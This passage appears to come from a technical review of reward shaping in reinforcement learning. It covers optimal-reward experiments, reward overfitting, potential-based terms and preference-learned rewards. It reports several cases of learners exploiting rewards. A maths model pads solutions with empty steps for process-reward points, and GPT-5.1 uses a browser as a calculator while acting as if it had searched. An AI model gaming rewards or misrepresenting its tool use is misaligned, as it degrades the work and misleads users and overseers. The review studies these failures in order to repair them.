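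Even the best of the two-number rewards that matched fitness partly served to guide learning. If a reward gives a positive number for being fed and 0 otherwise, the animal does very badly. Replacing the 0 with a small negative reward for each hungry step improves its results, even though both rewards express the same preference for being fed. The animal's value estimates start near 0, so with a small penalty per step, any action it has tried soon looks worse than one it hasn't, and it explores more.

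### Practising on empty boxes

In the second experiment, two boxes replace the food and water. To eat, the animal must open a closed box and eat on the next step, before the prey escapes. An open box closes with probability 0.1 at each step. Fitness is the number of meals. In one version the animal lives for 20,000 steps, and the boxes are empty for the first 10,000.

Of the 54,000 rewards the researchers searched, the best one for this version gave −0.05 for most hungry steps but −0.01 when a box was half open, so opening even an empty box raised the reward by 0.04. The animal spent the first half of its life running between empty boxes and opening them. When food appeared at step 10,000, it had already learned how to get to the boxes and open them, and its fitness rose at a nearly constant rate from then on. An animal with the best fitness-based reward had to start learning about boxes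 at that point.

No reward can raise fitness above zero during the first half, so anyone who evaluated the box term then would have seen no benefit. The term's benefit depends on how long the animal lives and on food arriving later, but not entirely on the delay. When the boxes had food throughout, the best reward still gave 0.1 or 0.2 for a half-open box and a small negative number for all other steps when the animal was hungry.

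Singh and colleagues argued in 2010 that a potential-based term would be a poor substitute. For a learner that stores its estimates in a table, such a term works like a set of starting estimates that experience gradually overwrites, so the animal might give up opening boxes before there was any food in them.

### Which limits a different reward can offset

Sorg and colleagues gave learners specific limitations and searched for rewards that would compensate for them. In their first experiment, a simulated bird moves through three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and each time the bird eats it, a new one appears at the end of another. The bird plans a fixed number of steps ahead, and it needs to plan eight steps ahead to find the worm from every position.

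The researchers added a bonus of 1 − 1/c for each action, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in that state. This encourages the bird to check places it has neglected. At some planning depths, the bonus helped at least as much as two extra steps of look-ahead. It made no difference to a bird that couldn't plan at all. It also made no difference to a bird that planned eight or more steps ahead, because that bird already behaved optimally with the goal as its reward.

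The next three experiments used birds that plan without a depth limit but have something wrong with their perception or their model of the world. The table gives the worms eaten per 1,000 steps:

| Handicap | What the best reward added | Goal only | Best reward | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the worm only from the same square | Bonus for neglected actions | 0.0086 | 74.5 | 115.3 |
| Can't tell two dark squares apart | Penalty for places it predicts badly | 13.8 | 89.5 | 90.3 |
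| Doesn't model how the wind depends on the worm's position | The same penalty | 33.5 | 80.6 | 82.6 |

In the first row, the reference is a learner that remembers which corridors it has checked. In the other two rows, the reference is the best behaviour that avoids the troublesome squares.

The bird in the first row, whose only reward was the goal, ate fewer than two worms in 200,000 steps, while a bird that moved at random ate about 1,200. Singh and colleagues (2010) explain that the planning bird gets stuck because it expects food wherever it last found some. In the dark-square experiment, the bird kept going in and out of the dark area on the same side because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side. The penalty for bad predictions made it take the longer way round. The rewards for the last two rows also include a small bonus for actions the bird has rarely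 tried, because otherwise it would avoid everything it had not yet learned to predict.

Sorg and colleagues also swapped the rewards between the dark world and the windy one. With the dark-world reward, the bird still ate 78.2 worms per 1,000 steps in the windy world, and the windy-world reward worked as well in the dark world as that world's own reward. This suggests that the penalty corrects for a weakness in how the bird models its world and is not tuned to one map. But both tests used the same kind of bird, so we can't tell from them whether the reward would help a different learner.

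Their last experiment used Acrobot, a standard problem in which a two-link arm has to swing its tip above a line. The best reward they found was the height of the tip minus 0.1, where the line is at a height of 0.5. It helped at every setting except the one where the learner's value estimates were coarsest. But an ideal learner that could hold the tip at 0.4 would collect 0.3 on every step forever and never cross the line. The learners in the experiment evidently didn't find this strategy, since the reward helped them finish sooner.

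All of these comparisons leave out the computing time needed to find the reward. Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, included it by making one program both search for a good reward and plan with it, within a fixed computing time per decision. On a small foraging task, this program did better than an ordinary planner when both had less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. With more time, it was better to use the goal as the reward and plan further ahead. Faster computers alone can therefore make a shaping term unnecessary.

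### When a useful reward reverses the goal

The terms so far roughly align with the goal, since the animal needs water and the bird needs to search. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) describes a case where the best reward can be the opposite of what the designer wants.

The learner lives in a grid with worms in one corner and fish in another. The designer values a worm at 0.04 and a fish at 1. The learner can easily find the worms and stay there eating them. To catch a fish, it has to pick up a worm, carry it across the grid without eating it, and use it as bait. Learning to do this takes about 12,000 steps. Sorg searched for the best reward separately for lifetimes from 1,000 to 50,000 steps.

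For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward strongly rewarded eating worms and heavily penalised eating fish. The learner had time to discover fishing but not to benefit from it, and the penalty kept it from trying. From 26,000 steps on, the best reward made eating fish rewarding and heavily penalised eating worms, so that the learner wouldn't eat its bait. When the reward was just the designer's own values, the learner needed a lifetime of about 40,000 steps before it took up fishing.

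The reward for a 25,000-step lifetime penalized fish even though the designer did not dislike them, but a reader would be right to worry about using that reward for longer lifetimes. The fish penalty gained very little, since the best reward had only a small advantage at lifetimes of 25,000 steps or less. The penalty on worms at longer lifetimes gained much more, about 450 points at the longest lifetimes, where the best total was under 3,000. The lifetime at which the penalty switched from fish to worms also depended on how often the learner acted at random, because random actions make it more likely to eat the bait on the way.

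### The same rewards with different learners

Booth and colleagues returned to the hungry and thirsty animal to test whether a reward that suits one learner suits others. They shortened each attempt to 200 steps and tried 5,196 rewards, leaving out those that obviously favoured drinking forever. For each reward, they trained ten Q-learning agents and added up the fitness the agents achieved during training. Then they changed one setting, trained new agents, and compared how the rewards ranked before and after the change.

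The rankings had little in common, as measured by Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a correlation of 0.07 between the two rankings. Ignoring ties, this means that two rewards picked at random kept their order about 53% or 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The other changes to the discount factor or learning rate gave correlations between 0.04 and 0.12. Comparing four algorithms on a smaller set of 107 rewards gave correlations from −0.08 to 0.25.

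Some of this disorder is probably noise, since ten runs are not many. One reward scored 232,055 with an algorithm called DDQN and 107 with another called A2C. In 30 further runs, the gap was smaller but still very large, with averages of about 139,000 and 15,000. For the Q-learning agents, the researchers also tested the best reward for one discount factor or learning rate against the three best rewards for another. It did significantly better in 16 of 18 tests.

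Thirst mattered much less to these learners. With a discount factor of 0.99, the best reward was −0.05 for every hungry step and 0.5 for every other step, which ignores thirst. For A2C and the related algorithm PPO, the best of the 107 rewards was the goal itself. These results are compatible with the 2009 result, because the attempts were much shorter and the training was different. But a designer who copied the 0.04 penalty from the earlier paper would have had no good reason to expect it to help.

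Booth and colleagues call a reward *overfitted* if it does better than some alternative in the learning contexts used to choose it, but worse across a wider range of contexts. Designing rewards by trial and error makes this likely, because it usually means trying rewards with one learner and keeping what works. In their survey of 24 practitioners, 92% had designed their most recent reward this way.

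They then watched 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly PhD students, design a reward for the same animal. Each had an hour and could choose the algorithm and its settings. All the available algorithms could learn from the plain goal, but 97% of participants added shaping anyway. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted it. This test was fairly easy to fail, because a participant counted as overfitting if any reward they had rejected did much better than their final choice with even one of three standard algorithms.

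More worryingly, 53% of the 30 submitted rewards did not encode the task, meaning that in at least one layout of food and water, the best behaviour under the reward got less food than the best behaviour under the goal. One participant reasoned that being fed and not thirsty was best, being hungry and thirsty was worst, and avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger. They gave 0.3 for every step spent hungry but not thirsty, so the best policy was to drink forever. Most participants (83%) ranked the states this way, by how good each one seemed. Only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time.

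Overfitting a reward to one algorithm is a separate problem from failing to encode the task, since a reward can encode the task perfectly and still suit only that algorithm. A reward that fails to encode the task can also work well, as with the height bonus in Acrobot, because the learner never finds the behaviour that would earn the most reward. This second kind of reward needs more care, since a better learner might find that behaviour.

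The claim that a term helps learning therefore applies only to the learning context in which someone observed the benefit. It is a good reason to keep the term, but it should come with a description of that context. If the team later switches algorithms or trains for ten times as long, the old evidence no longer supports the term. Evidence that a term is unnecessary is also limited to the context it came from.

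### Two forms of the same guidance on a humanoid

If a term helps only in such specific conditions, a designer might prefer a form of guidance that does less damage when the context changes. Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, compared two forms on a simulated running robot. To a basic reward for following velocity commands, with penalties such as those for torque and jerky motion, they added three common shaping terms for an upright body, a body height of 0.6 metres, and well-placed leg joints. One version gave these terms directly at every step. The other used each term as a potential and rewarded only changes in it.

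With weights tuned for each version, the potential-based version learned slightly faster than the direct version and ended slightly higher on the basic reward. Its results also varied less between runs, with a variance of 0.95 compared with 1.9. The robot with no shaping also scored well on the basic reward, but it ran with its legs turned inward and often fell in fast turns, and both kinds of shaping fixed these problems.

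The difference was much larger when the researchers varied the weight of each term from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. The potential-based version worked about equally well throughout. When the direct version's weights were large, the robot neglected the basic reward to satisfy the shaping terms. The term for keeping the body upright did the most harm, because a running robot has to lean and sway. Even at the tuned weights, the direct version ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, very close to the target, while the potential-based version settled at 0.639 metres.

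The researchers left the discount out of the potential-based terms because training was unstable with it. As they acknowledge, this gives up the theoretical guarantee. The size of the loss is easy to work out:

$$\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big] + (1-\gamma)\,\Phi(s')$$

The part in brackets is an ordinary potential-based term. The rest is a direct reward with a weight of 1 − γ, which is 0.01 at the robot's discount factor of 0.99. The direct version gave the height term a weight of 2, so the leftover reward for being near 0.6 metres was 200 times smaller in the potential-based version. Multiplying the term's weight by ten raises the leftover weight only to 0.1. This probably explains much of why the weights mattered so little, and suggests that a small departure from the theorem can be a reasonable choice on a particular robot.

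The result is useful to a designer who has to retune a reward for each new learner, but it comes from one robot and one algorithm. It also doesn't help with terms that are meant to change behaviour permanently, such as the bird's bonus for neglected actions, which has to keep working for as long as there are worms to find.

### Rewards found by search

The early experiments found their rewards by trying thousands of combinations of numbers. Language models now search for solutions to the optimal reward problem by writing candidate rewards as code. In *Eureka* (2023), a model reads a task description and the environment's source code, then writes a batch of reward functions. A separate fitness function scores each one, and the model uses the best candidate and its score to write the next batch.

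*R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states the problem in the same two-level form, and uses the task measure only to select rewards, hiding it from the learner. The language model has three roles: proposing unusual rewards, combining good ones, and adjusting the best reward so far to make training more stable. The last role improves the fit between reward and learner without trying to describe the goal better. The system keeps the five best rewards it has found, so a bad batch can't erase earlier progress.

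They tested several search methods on six simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that a sparse reward for success gets 0 and the reward written by the benchmark's designers gets 1. Eureka averaged 1.46 and their own method 2.49. Most of the gap comes from one task, in which a robot arm has to open a cabinet. The designers' reward did poorly there (0.12 before scaling, compared with 1.00 for the new method), so the new method's scaled score on that task is about 8.1. Over the other five tasks, the new method averages about 1.36 and Eureka about 1.13. Search seems to find better rewards than experts write, but usually only moderately better ones.

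A reward found by automated search deserves as much suspicion as one designed by trial and error, and perhaps more, because the search tries many more candidates than a person would and keeps whichever ones produce the best learner in its own setup. Booth and colleagues' results give good reason to expect that some of the reward's advantage will disappear with another algorithm, and high scores in the original setup can't rule this out.

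Some newer methods combine training with other checks to choose between candidate rewards. *EvoNav* (2026), which designs rewards for robot navigation, first checks whether each candidate ranks a set of recorded trajectories in roughly the same order as rules derived from the target measures. Only the better candidates go on to longer tests, which saves computing time. The check also favours rewards that resemble the goal, so it would probably reject the reward that penalised eating fish, even for a learner that would have benefited from it. That may be a worthwhile tradeoff for a designer who expects to change learners later.

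Guidance can also be temporary. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports on language models that never solved certain hard problems, however many attempts they had. When training started with a dense reward and then switched to a binary one for success or failure, the models went suddenly from failure to mastery. The outcome depended heavily on the reward design, the mix of training data, the difficulty of the task and the rest of the training recipe. The dense reward seems to have been very useful to models that had no successes to learn from, and after the switch they finished training on the goal itself.

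The environment can change while the guidance stays in place. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) compares a reward selected by evolutionary search with one found by random search on the same budget. It then tests the selected reward on a task not used in the search, and in an environment with an exploit that was absent during selection. As the title indicates, the shortcut broke the reward. The search could not penalise this weakness because no learner could exploit it during selection.

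## Shaping terms that learners exploited

A weakness in a reward does no harm until a learner exploits it. Most of the shaping terms that learners exploited had looked sensible beforehand.

### Bicycles, soccer balls and boats

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted a learner to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. Because it had to balance and find its way at the same time, a reward for arriving would probably have come too rarely to teach it much. They therefore rewarded it for driving towards the goal, but did not penalise it for driving away. The learner rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting rewards on each lap while it headed towards the goal.

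This is the pacing problem from the three-cell corridor, and a potential-based term fixes it in the same way, but a time limit does not. In a small undiscounted example from Klassen, reaching the goal earns 100 and each step forward and back earns a total of 1, so the best plan under a time limit is to pace until just enough time remains to reach the goal.

Ng and colleagues traced some well-known bugs of this kind to terms that are not potential-based. In another often-told example from the time, designers rewarded a soccer robot for touching the ball because possession matters in soccer. The robot learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible. The usual account is brief and gives no numbers, but a simple calculation shows how a potential-based term would fix the problem. Suppose the potential is 1 while the robot has the ball and 0 otherwise, with a discount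 factor of 0.99. Gaining the ball gives a reward of 0.99. Losing it on the next step gives −1, which is discounted to −0.99, so the two cancel.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known game case, a learner in a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The learner found a place where it could circle and hit the same targets each time they reappeared, and it never finished the race. The researchers had used the game's own score as a stand-in for racing well and had added no shaping term, so a reviewer who checked only added terms would have missed the fault. The targets probably do guide human players, since someone who hits them is usually racing too. Rewarding the finishing position would fix the mismatch, but a beginner that never finishes would then have nothing to learn from.

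A more recent robot case is harder to classify. *Exploring the RL problem*, a tutorial in NVIDIA's documentation for its Isaac Lab simulator, trains small wheeled robots to drive in a commanded direction. Its reward multiplies two numbers, the robot's forward speed v and how well its heading matches the command:

$$r = v\cos\theta$$

Here θ is the angle between the heading and the command. When the command pointed behind them, the robots learned to drive in reverse. Both factors are then negative, so their product is positive.

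The tutorial calls this a degenerate solution but says it may be desirable. The reward measures travel correctly, because v cos θ is the robot's speed in the commanded direction. If the designer also wants the robot to face the way it is going, the reward leaves out part of the goal. One repair is to replace cos θ with exp(cos θ), which is always positive, so reversing always loses reward. The robot then earns 2.72 per unit of speed for driving forwards in the commanded direction, but it also earns 0.37 per unit for driving forwards in the opposite direction, which could mislead a robot that hasn't yet learned to turn.

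### A process reward that paid for empty steps

A language model solving a maths problem has the same difficulty as the cyclist, because a program can check its final answer only at the end of a long solution. A *process reward* scores each intermediate step. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested whether adding process rewards to a reward for correct answers would help.

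They trained a reward model to judge whether a solution was correct up to each step. If r_k is its score after step k, between 0 and 1, then a solution with K steps received

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k + 5C$$

where C is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The full objective also included a penalty for drifting away from the original model. The learner was Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, and the test was MATH, a set of competition problems.

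The model learned to write many short steps. Asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it produced "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers" and "Establish formula", which scored 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96, though it did none of these things. Later steps were single words or an emoji. These scored only 0.12 to 0.20, but each one still added to the response's return, which reached 146.42. A correct answer was worth 5. Accuracy fell from 24.90% before training to 11.16% after one pass through the training questions, and got worse after that. Training with only the reward for correct answers raised accuracy to 30.58%.

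The reward model probably gave high scores to empty steps because of how Gao and colleagues labelled its training data. For each step, a larger model tried eight times to finish the solution from that point, and the step was labelled correct if any attempt reached the right answer. An empty step doesn't stop the larger model from succeeding, so it will usually get the same label as the step before it. The score is therefore a fairly good estimate of whether the solution is still on track, which makes it a natural potential function. But the training reward added the whole potential at every step instead of only the change in it. In the three-cell corridor, this would be like rewarding the learner for standing near the goal.

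Two common repairs, subtracting a penalty for each step and dividing the scores by the number of steps, didn't work. Gao and colleagues padded correct solutions with nonsense steps such as "Step done.", copies of a middle step, or copies of the last sentence, and compared their returns with those of the originals. Under both repairs, some padded versions still had higher returns. This test needs no training, so a reviewer can run it on any process reward before training starts.

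When the scores were standardised, as they had been for an earlier maths model, accuracy was 29.66% after two passes through the data but fell to 12.36% after five, so a short trial run would have missed the problem.

### How Clip and Delta limit the total

Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs of their own. *Clip* subtracts a threshold η from each score and then replaces any positive result with 0:

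$$r_k^{\text{clip}} = \min(r_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

With η = 0.9, the opening steps in the example above all earn 0, and a meaningless step that scored 0.20 now earns −0.70. Extra steps can never add to the return. The best behaviour can still change, because a correct solution with eight steps that score 0.20 each gets 5 − 5.6 = −0.6, which is less than a wrong answer gets if all its steps score above 0.9.

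*Delta* pays the difference between neighbouring scores:

$$r_k^{\text{delta}} = \begin{cases} r_k - r_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1 \\ r_k & \text{if } k = K-1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = K \end{cases}$$

Added up over a whole solution, everything cancels except the score of the first step:

$$(r_1 - r_2) + (r_2 - r_3) + \dots + (r_{K-2} - r_{K-1}) + r_{K-1} = r_1$$

If the first five of six steps score 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.93, their rewards are 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.93, which sum to 0.98. Adding more steps would leave the sum at 0.98.

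This cancellation resembles the one in the 1999 theorem but leaves a different term. A potential-based term leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the question. Delta leaves the score of a step that the model wrote, so it is not policy-invariant, and the model can still gain reward by writing an opening that the reward model scores highly. Raising the first score from 0.70 to 0.98 adds as much expected reward as a 5.6-percentage-point increase in the chance of a correct answer. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, an opening can add at most the equivalent of 20 percentage points.

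Delta also has a flaw that does not show in the total reward. PPO, the training algorithm, credits each step with the rewards from that step onwards. Because r_k is subtracted in the reward for step k − 1, the credit for step k does not include that subtraction. Gao and colleagues prove that the rewards from step k onwards add up to r_k + 5C for any step except the last, and to 5C for the last. At every point the model therefore gets up to 1 more credit for writing another step than for finishing, although the extra step adds nothing to the total. Applying Clip first removes this incentive, because clipped scores are never positive.

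The table gives the small model's accuracy on MATH. The first column of results is for decoding that always picks the most likely next token, and the second is for random sampling.

| Training reward | Likeliest token | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Correct answer only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| + reward model that judges the final answer | 30.57% | 27.12% |
| + process reward, after one pass | 11.16% | 14.68% |
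| + process reward with Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| + process reward with Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| + process reward with Clip and Delta | 31.44% | 28.20% |

The best of these rewards beats the reward for correct answers alone by 0.86 points, or 43 of the 5,000 test problems, which could easily be chance. The results from all six models are slightly better evidence of a benefit. Adding the process reward with both repairs improved every model's accuracy by between 0.4 and 1.8 points when answers were sampled. When the models always chose the most likely token, it helped five of them by less than a point each and made the sixth slightly worse. So the repairs turned a very harmful term into a mildly useful one, but deleting the term would have sacrificed little accuracy.

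### Bonuses for length, format and tool use

*SHAPE* (2026) describes reward models that score steps as prone to reward hacking, and contrasts them with a rule-based progress reward from 2025 that it calls "not hackable". Odd text can't cause scoring errors in a fixed rule the way it can in a trained network, but the cyclist's bonus was also a fixed rule, and the learner still exploited it. A progress reward is safe from that kind of exploitation only if losing progress subtracts as much reward as gaining it adds.

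In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a survey of more than 250 papers, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) argue that a bias towards long answers, wrong credit for individual steps and unfaithful explanations all come from the same tension between optimising a stand-in for good reasoning and getting good reasoning. This is plausible, but a reviewer still has to find out which part of the training causes each problem, because it isn't always the reward.

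Responses can grow longer during training even if the reward ignores length. One cause is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which many developers use to train language models. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and compares their rewards. In its usual form, it averages the update for each response over the response's length, so each word of a long wrong answer is discouraged less than each word of a short one. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, credits the work on a variant called Dr. GRPO with finding and removing this bias. A reviewer who sees responses getting longer should check the algorithm before looking for a length bonus in the reward.

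In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe a habit of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 that they call calculator hacking. The model used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. A reward for using the browser would encourage this, because doing a simple sum is an easy way to earn it. The behaviour alone doesn't prove that the reward contained such a term; that would take the kind of tracing OpenAI did in the goblin case.

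Calculator hacking was also hard to predict before release. Williams and colleagues took conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write the next response. For GPT-5.4, this method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns. The actual rate after release was 35.2, or about one turn in 2,800. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the test setup and the real product. Tests for tool-use exploits should therefore use tools that behave as they do in deployment.

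Verma trained small models on a tight budget and reports mostly on what went wrong. In one case the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. When a learner starts to exploit a reward with several components, Verma recommends *gating* it on correctness, so that the extra components count only when the answer is right. But Verma also reports needless, repeated tool calls in training without rewards for behaviour, so deleting every behavioural term is not necessarily safer.

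Gating can provide a guarantee that is weaker than policy invariance but still useful. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) gives only correct responses a base reward and a non-negative bonus, and any response can receive a format penalty. The paper proves that a correct response always gets at least the base reward before any format penalty, and concludes that training will consistently favour correct responses over wrong ones.

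That conclusion holds as long as the largest format penalty is smaller than the base reward, which a reviewer can check by comparing two numbers in the code. If the base reward is 1 and the format penalty is 1.5, a correct answer in the wrong format can score −0.5, while a wrong answer in the right format scores 0.

A gated bonus can also be part of the goal. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to write specifications, formal statements of what a program does. A verifier can confirm that the program satisfies a specification, but a specification that allows any output also passes. The researchers therefore add a reward for the fraction of impossible outputs that the specification rules out, and give it only after verification succeeds.

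The bonus rewards a specification for rejecting outputs that the program could never produce. For a program that finds the largest number in a list, a specification that says only that the result is at least as large as every entry rejects one of four such outputs, since it would allow 100 as the maximum of 3, 1, 4, 1 and 5. Adding that the result must be in the list raises the score to three out of four. A specification that no output could satisfy would reject all four, so the bonus applies only to specifications that pass the verifier. The bonus fixes a reward that a learner could otherwise have earned with empty specifications, but a reviewer who thought passing the verifier was the whole goal might mistake it for shaping.

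### A disputed claim of policy invariance

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, also gate a bonus on correctness, but they claim much more for it. They built a reward model that scores the quality of a model's reasoning, including whether it is well organised and free of repetition. They trained it on 103,000 pairs of solutions with correct answers, using another language model to judge which solution in each pair reasoned better. The training reward is

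$$r = r_v\,\big(1 - \alpha + \alpha\,\sigma(r_t)\big)$$

where r_v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, r_t is the reasoning score, σ squeezes that score into the range from 0 to 1, and α is 0.2. A wrong answer gets 0, and a correct one gets between 0.8 and 1.

The new reward does not have the same set of optimal policies as r_v alone, although the paper states as a theorem that it does. Suppose a question has two correct solutions, with squeezed reasoning scores of 0.9 and 0.3. Under r_v both get 1, so a policy that always writes either one is optimal. Under the new reward they get 0.98 and 0.86, so only the policy that always writes the first is optimal.

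The error is in how the proof treats the end of a response. Zhang and colleagues define a potential for each partial response, equal to its reasoning score if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. They set the score of the bare question to 0 and add up the shaping terms over T steps:

$$\gamma^T\,\Phi(\text{final response}) - \Phi(\text{question}) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(\text{final response})$$

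The paper concludes that the bonus for a whole response is the reasoning score of the final response, so nobody has to score the partial ones. But this score is the potential of a terminal state, which must be 0 for the invariance theorem to apply, and setting it to 0 would have removed the whole bonus. The potential also depends on whether the final answer will be correct, which a partial response doesn't determine, so it isn't a function of the state.

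If a model can answer every question correctly with certainty, any policy that is optimal under the new reward is also optimal under r_v. The bonus then only affects which of the perfect policies are optimal. Real models make mistakes, and for them the bonus can outweigh accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time with a squeezed reasoning score of 0.1 gets an average reward of 0.9 × 0.82 = 0.74, while one that is right 80% of the time with a score of 0.95 gets 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.79. In the worst case, a model could earn the higher reward with only just over four fifths of the other model's accuracy.

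The small value of α also protects less than it seems to. Zhang and colleagues train with GRPO, which subtracts the average reward of a group of responses and divides by the group's standard deviation. When every response in the group is correct, α cancels out:

$$\frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)} = \frac{\sigma_i - \text{mean}(\sigma)}{\text{std}(\sigma)}$$

Here σ_i is the squeezed reasoning score of response i. On questions that the model always gets right, the reasoning score alone determines the update, just as strongly with α = 0.01 as with α = 0.2. This fits the bonus's purpose of separating good correct solutions from poor ones, but it means a reviewer can't judge the bonus's influence from its weight.

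The bonus still seems to help current learners, even though it changes which behaviour is best, as the thirst penalty did for the simulated animal. Zhang and colleagues trained three models, and average accuracy on science and maths benchmarks was 2.0 to 3.9 points higher with the bonus than with the reward for correct answers alone. They also found that the reasoning improved, but the judge was the same language model that had labelled the reward model's training data, so the accuracy results are better evidence. Hounwanou and colleagues recommend that anyone who shapes rewards with a language model either use a potential or explicitly justify not using one. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark results would be a reasonable start on that justification, but their theorem would not.

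### What made the terms exploitable

The cyclist, the soccer robot, the boat and the maths model could all collect the same reward repeatedly. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* notes that bonuses paid at every step are a particular problem in tasks that end, because they can favour delaying the end. How much this matters depends on the size of the bonus relative to the outcome reward. If a loop of L steps pays b each time round, repeating it forever is worth

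$$\frac{b}{1 - \gamma^L}$$

when the learner collects b at the start of each lap. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a ten-step loop, this comes to about 10.5b, so the bonus has to be less than about a tenth of what the outcome is worth from that point. Gao and colleagues' objective has no discount, so only the length of the response limited how much the model could collect. Six steps at 0.9 were already worth more than a correct answer.

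Penalizing lost progress would have fixed the bicycle's reward but not the process reward, because an empty step loses no progress. The designer has to stop rewarding progress that the learner has already made. Rewarding only the change in the score from one step to the next does this, and it also penalizes losses. An empty step that moves the score from 0.98 to 0.97 would then receive −0.01 instead of the 0.97 it received under the original reward.

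Gating instead stops a learner from giving up a correct answer to collect more bonuses, but it doesn't stop the learner from collecting them repeatedly once the answer is right. If Gao and colleagues had given the model the sum of the step scores only for correct solutions, it would have had to solve the problem, but it could still have increased its reward by padding the solution while keeping the answer correct.

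## Whether a learned reward model's odd preference can be shaping

Designers chose the intermediate rewards in all of these cases, but a reward model trained on human comparisons can contain guidance that nobody decided to include, because people often judge behaviour by where it is leading. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a 2018 example in which researchers trained agents to play Atari games with rewards learned from people. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder to get a key. The learned reward was high at the top of the ladder, so the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

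Guidance that enters this way can also be harmless, depending on what the labellers compared and whether the reward model scores single steps or whole responses.

### What people compare

Labellers often see two short stretches of behaviour, called *segments*, and choose the better one. Most training methods assume that they choose by *partial return*, the sum of the rewards inside each segment:

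$$P(h_1 \succ h_2) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{h_1} r - \sum_{h_2} r\Big)$$

Here h₁ and h₂ are the segments, r is the reward the labeller has in mind, and σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead compare *regret*, which measures how far each segment departs from the best possible choices:

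$$P(h_1 \succ h_2) = \sigma\big(\text{regret}(h_2) - \text{regret}(h_1)\big), \qquad \text{regret}(h) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big]$$

V*(s) is the best expected return from state s, and Q*(s, a) is the best expected return after first taking action a in s. Each bracket is the negative of the optimal advantage, so it is 0 for a best action and positive for any other.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the two accounts predict different choices. Every step in a grid gives a reward of −1 until the learner reaches the goal. One segment takes two steps towards the goal and the other takes two steps away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return formula predicts that people will choose each segment half the time. Each step away adds 2 to the regret,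 1 for the step itself and 1 for the step back, so the segment that moves away has a regret of 4 and the segment that approaches the goal has a regret of 0. The regret formula therefore predicts that 98% of people will choose the segment that approaches the goal.

In 2022, Knox and colleagues tested both accounts by teaching people a delivery game and asking them to compare pairs of segments. The game's rewards were stated as sums of money. After removing inattentive participants, they had 1,812 answers from 50 people. The average prediction loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing, which correspond to giving a typical answer a probability of about 57%, 54% and 50%. Regret did better than partial return, but neither formula predicted individual answers well.

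The wording of the question also affects labellers' answers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) found that people with no special training again leaned towards regret when asked "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had better immediate outcomes moved the answers slightly but significantly towards partial return. Asking which path reflected better decision-making moved them towards regret, but with nine people in each group, that shift could easily be chance. A reviewer who wants to know what a reward model has learned should therefore start by reading the labelling instructions.

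### What training recovers

The usual training method fits a score to each step so that the difference between two segments' total scores predicts which one people choose. The best-fitting score is the reward if people choose by partial return, and the optimal advantage if they choose by regret. The code is the same in both cases, and developers use the result as a reward.

In the three-cell corridor from earlier, exact training on regret-based choices would give a reward of 0 for every step right, −0.17 for stepping left from cell 1 and −0.19 for stepping left from cell 2. This looks badly wrong because the step into the goal, the only one with any true reward, now earns nothing, while two harmless steps are penalized.

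Knox and colleagues proved in 2023 that a reward like this has the same optimal policies as the true one. No score is above 0, so no policy can have a return above 0. Every state has at least one action that scores 0, so a policy that always takes such actions achieves that maximum. These are the actions that were optimal under the true reward. The proof holds for any discount factor, so the learner's discount need not match the one the labellers had in mind.

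As the corridor showed earlier, shaping the true reward with V* as the potential gives the same scores. In general, the shaped reward averaged over the possible next states is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma V^*(s')\big] - V^*(s) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

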